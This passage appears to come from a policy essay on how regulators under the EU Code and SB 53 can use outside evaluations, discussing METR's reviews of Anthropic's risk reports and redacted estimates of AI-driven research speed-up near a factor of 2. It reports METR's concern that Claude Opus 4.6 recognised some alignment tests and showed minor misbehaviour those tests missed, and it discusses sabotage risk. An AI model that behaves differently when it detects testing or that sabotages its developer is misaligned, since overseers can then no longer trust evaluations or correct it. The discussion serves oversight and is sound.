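METR agreed with Anthropic that the model posed little danger but found Anthropic's argument inadequate. A regulator who knew only of the agreement might accept the same argument again for a stronger model, while one who knew only of the criticism might stop the current model. Knowing both, the regulator could let the current model stay in use, set a capability level at which the approval would lapse, and require better evidence about monitoring before then. Measure 7.2 of the EU Code already requires developers to describe when their justification would stop holding, and Anthropic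 could use METR's reasoning to write that description.

METR had also accepted a conclusion while criticising its support before the October review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found that several subclaims needed more analysis and experiments. It worried that the model had recognised some of the alignment tests, and noted minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that anyone deciding before release would not have.

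In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported the company's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development.

### When the public cannot see the evidence

METR had much more access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

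That reason is serious because publishing a faster way to build powerful AI could increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. It also suits a company with competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement about evidence they could not see.

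The removed material can matter a lot when an estimate is near a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

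The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97, and those figures warrant different decisions. If a developer had set a risk tier at a factor of 2 under the EU Code, a model at 1.2 might stay below it after a safety margin was added, but a margin of just 2% would put a model at 1.97 over it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

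Regulators can obtain evidence that the public cannot see. The AI Office can demand it and must protect any trade secrets it contains, and SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of what they publish. An official reviewing a case like this should ask both the developer and the outside evaluator for the central estimate, the range around it and the distance to the threshold. The developer should not edit the evaluator's answers.
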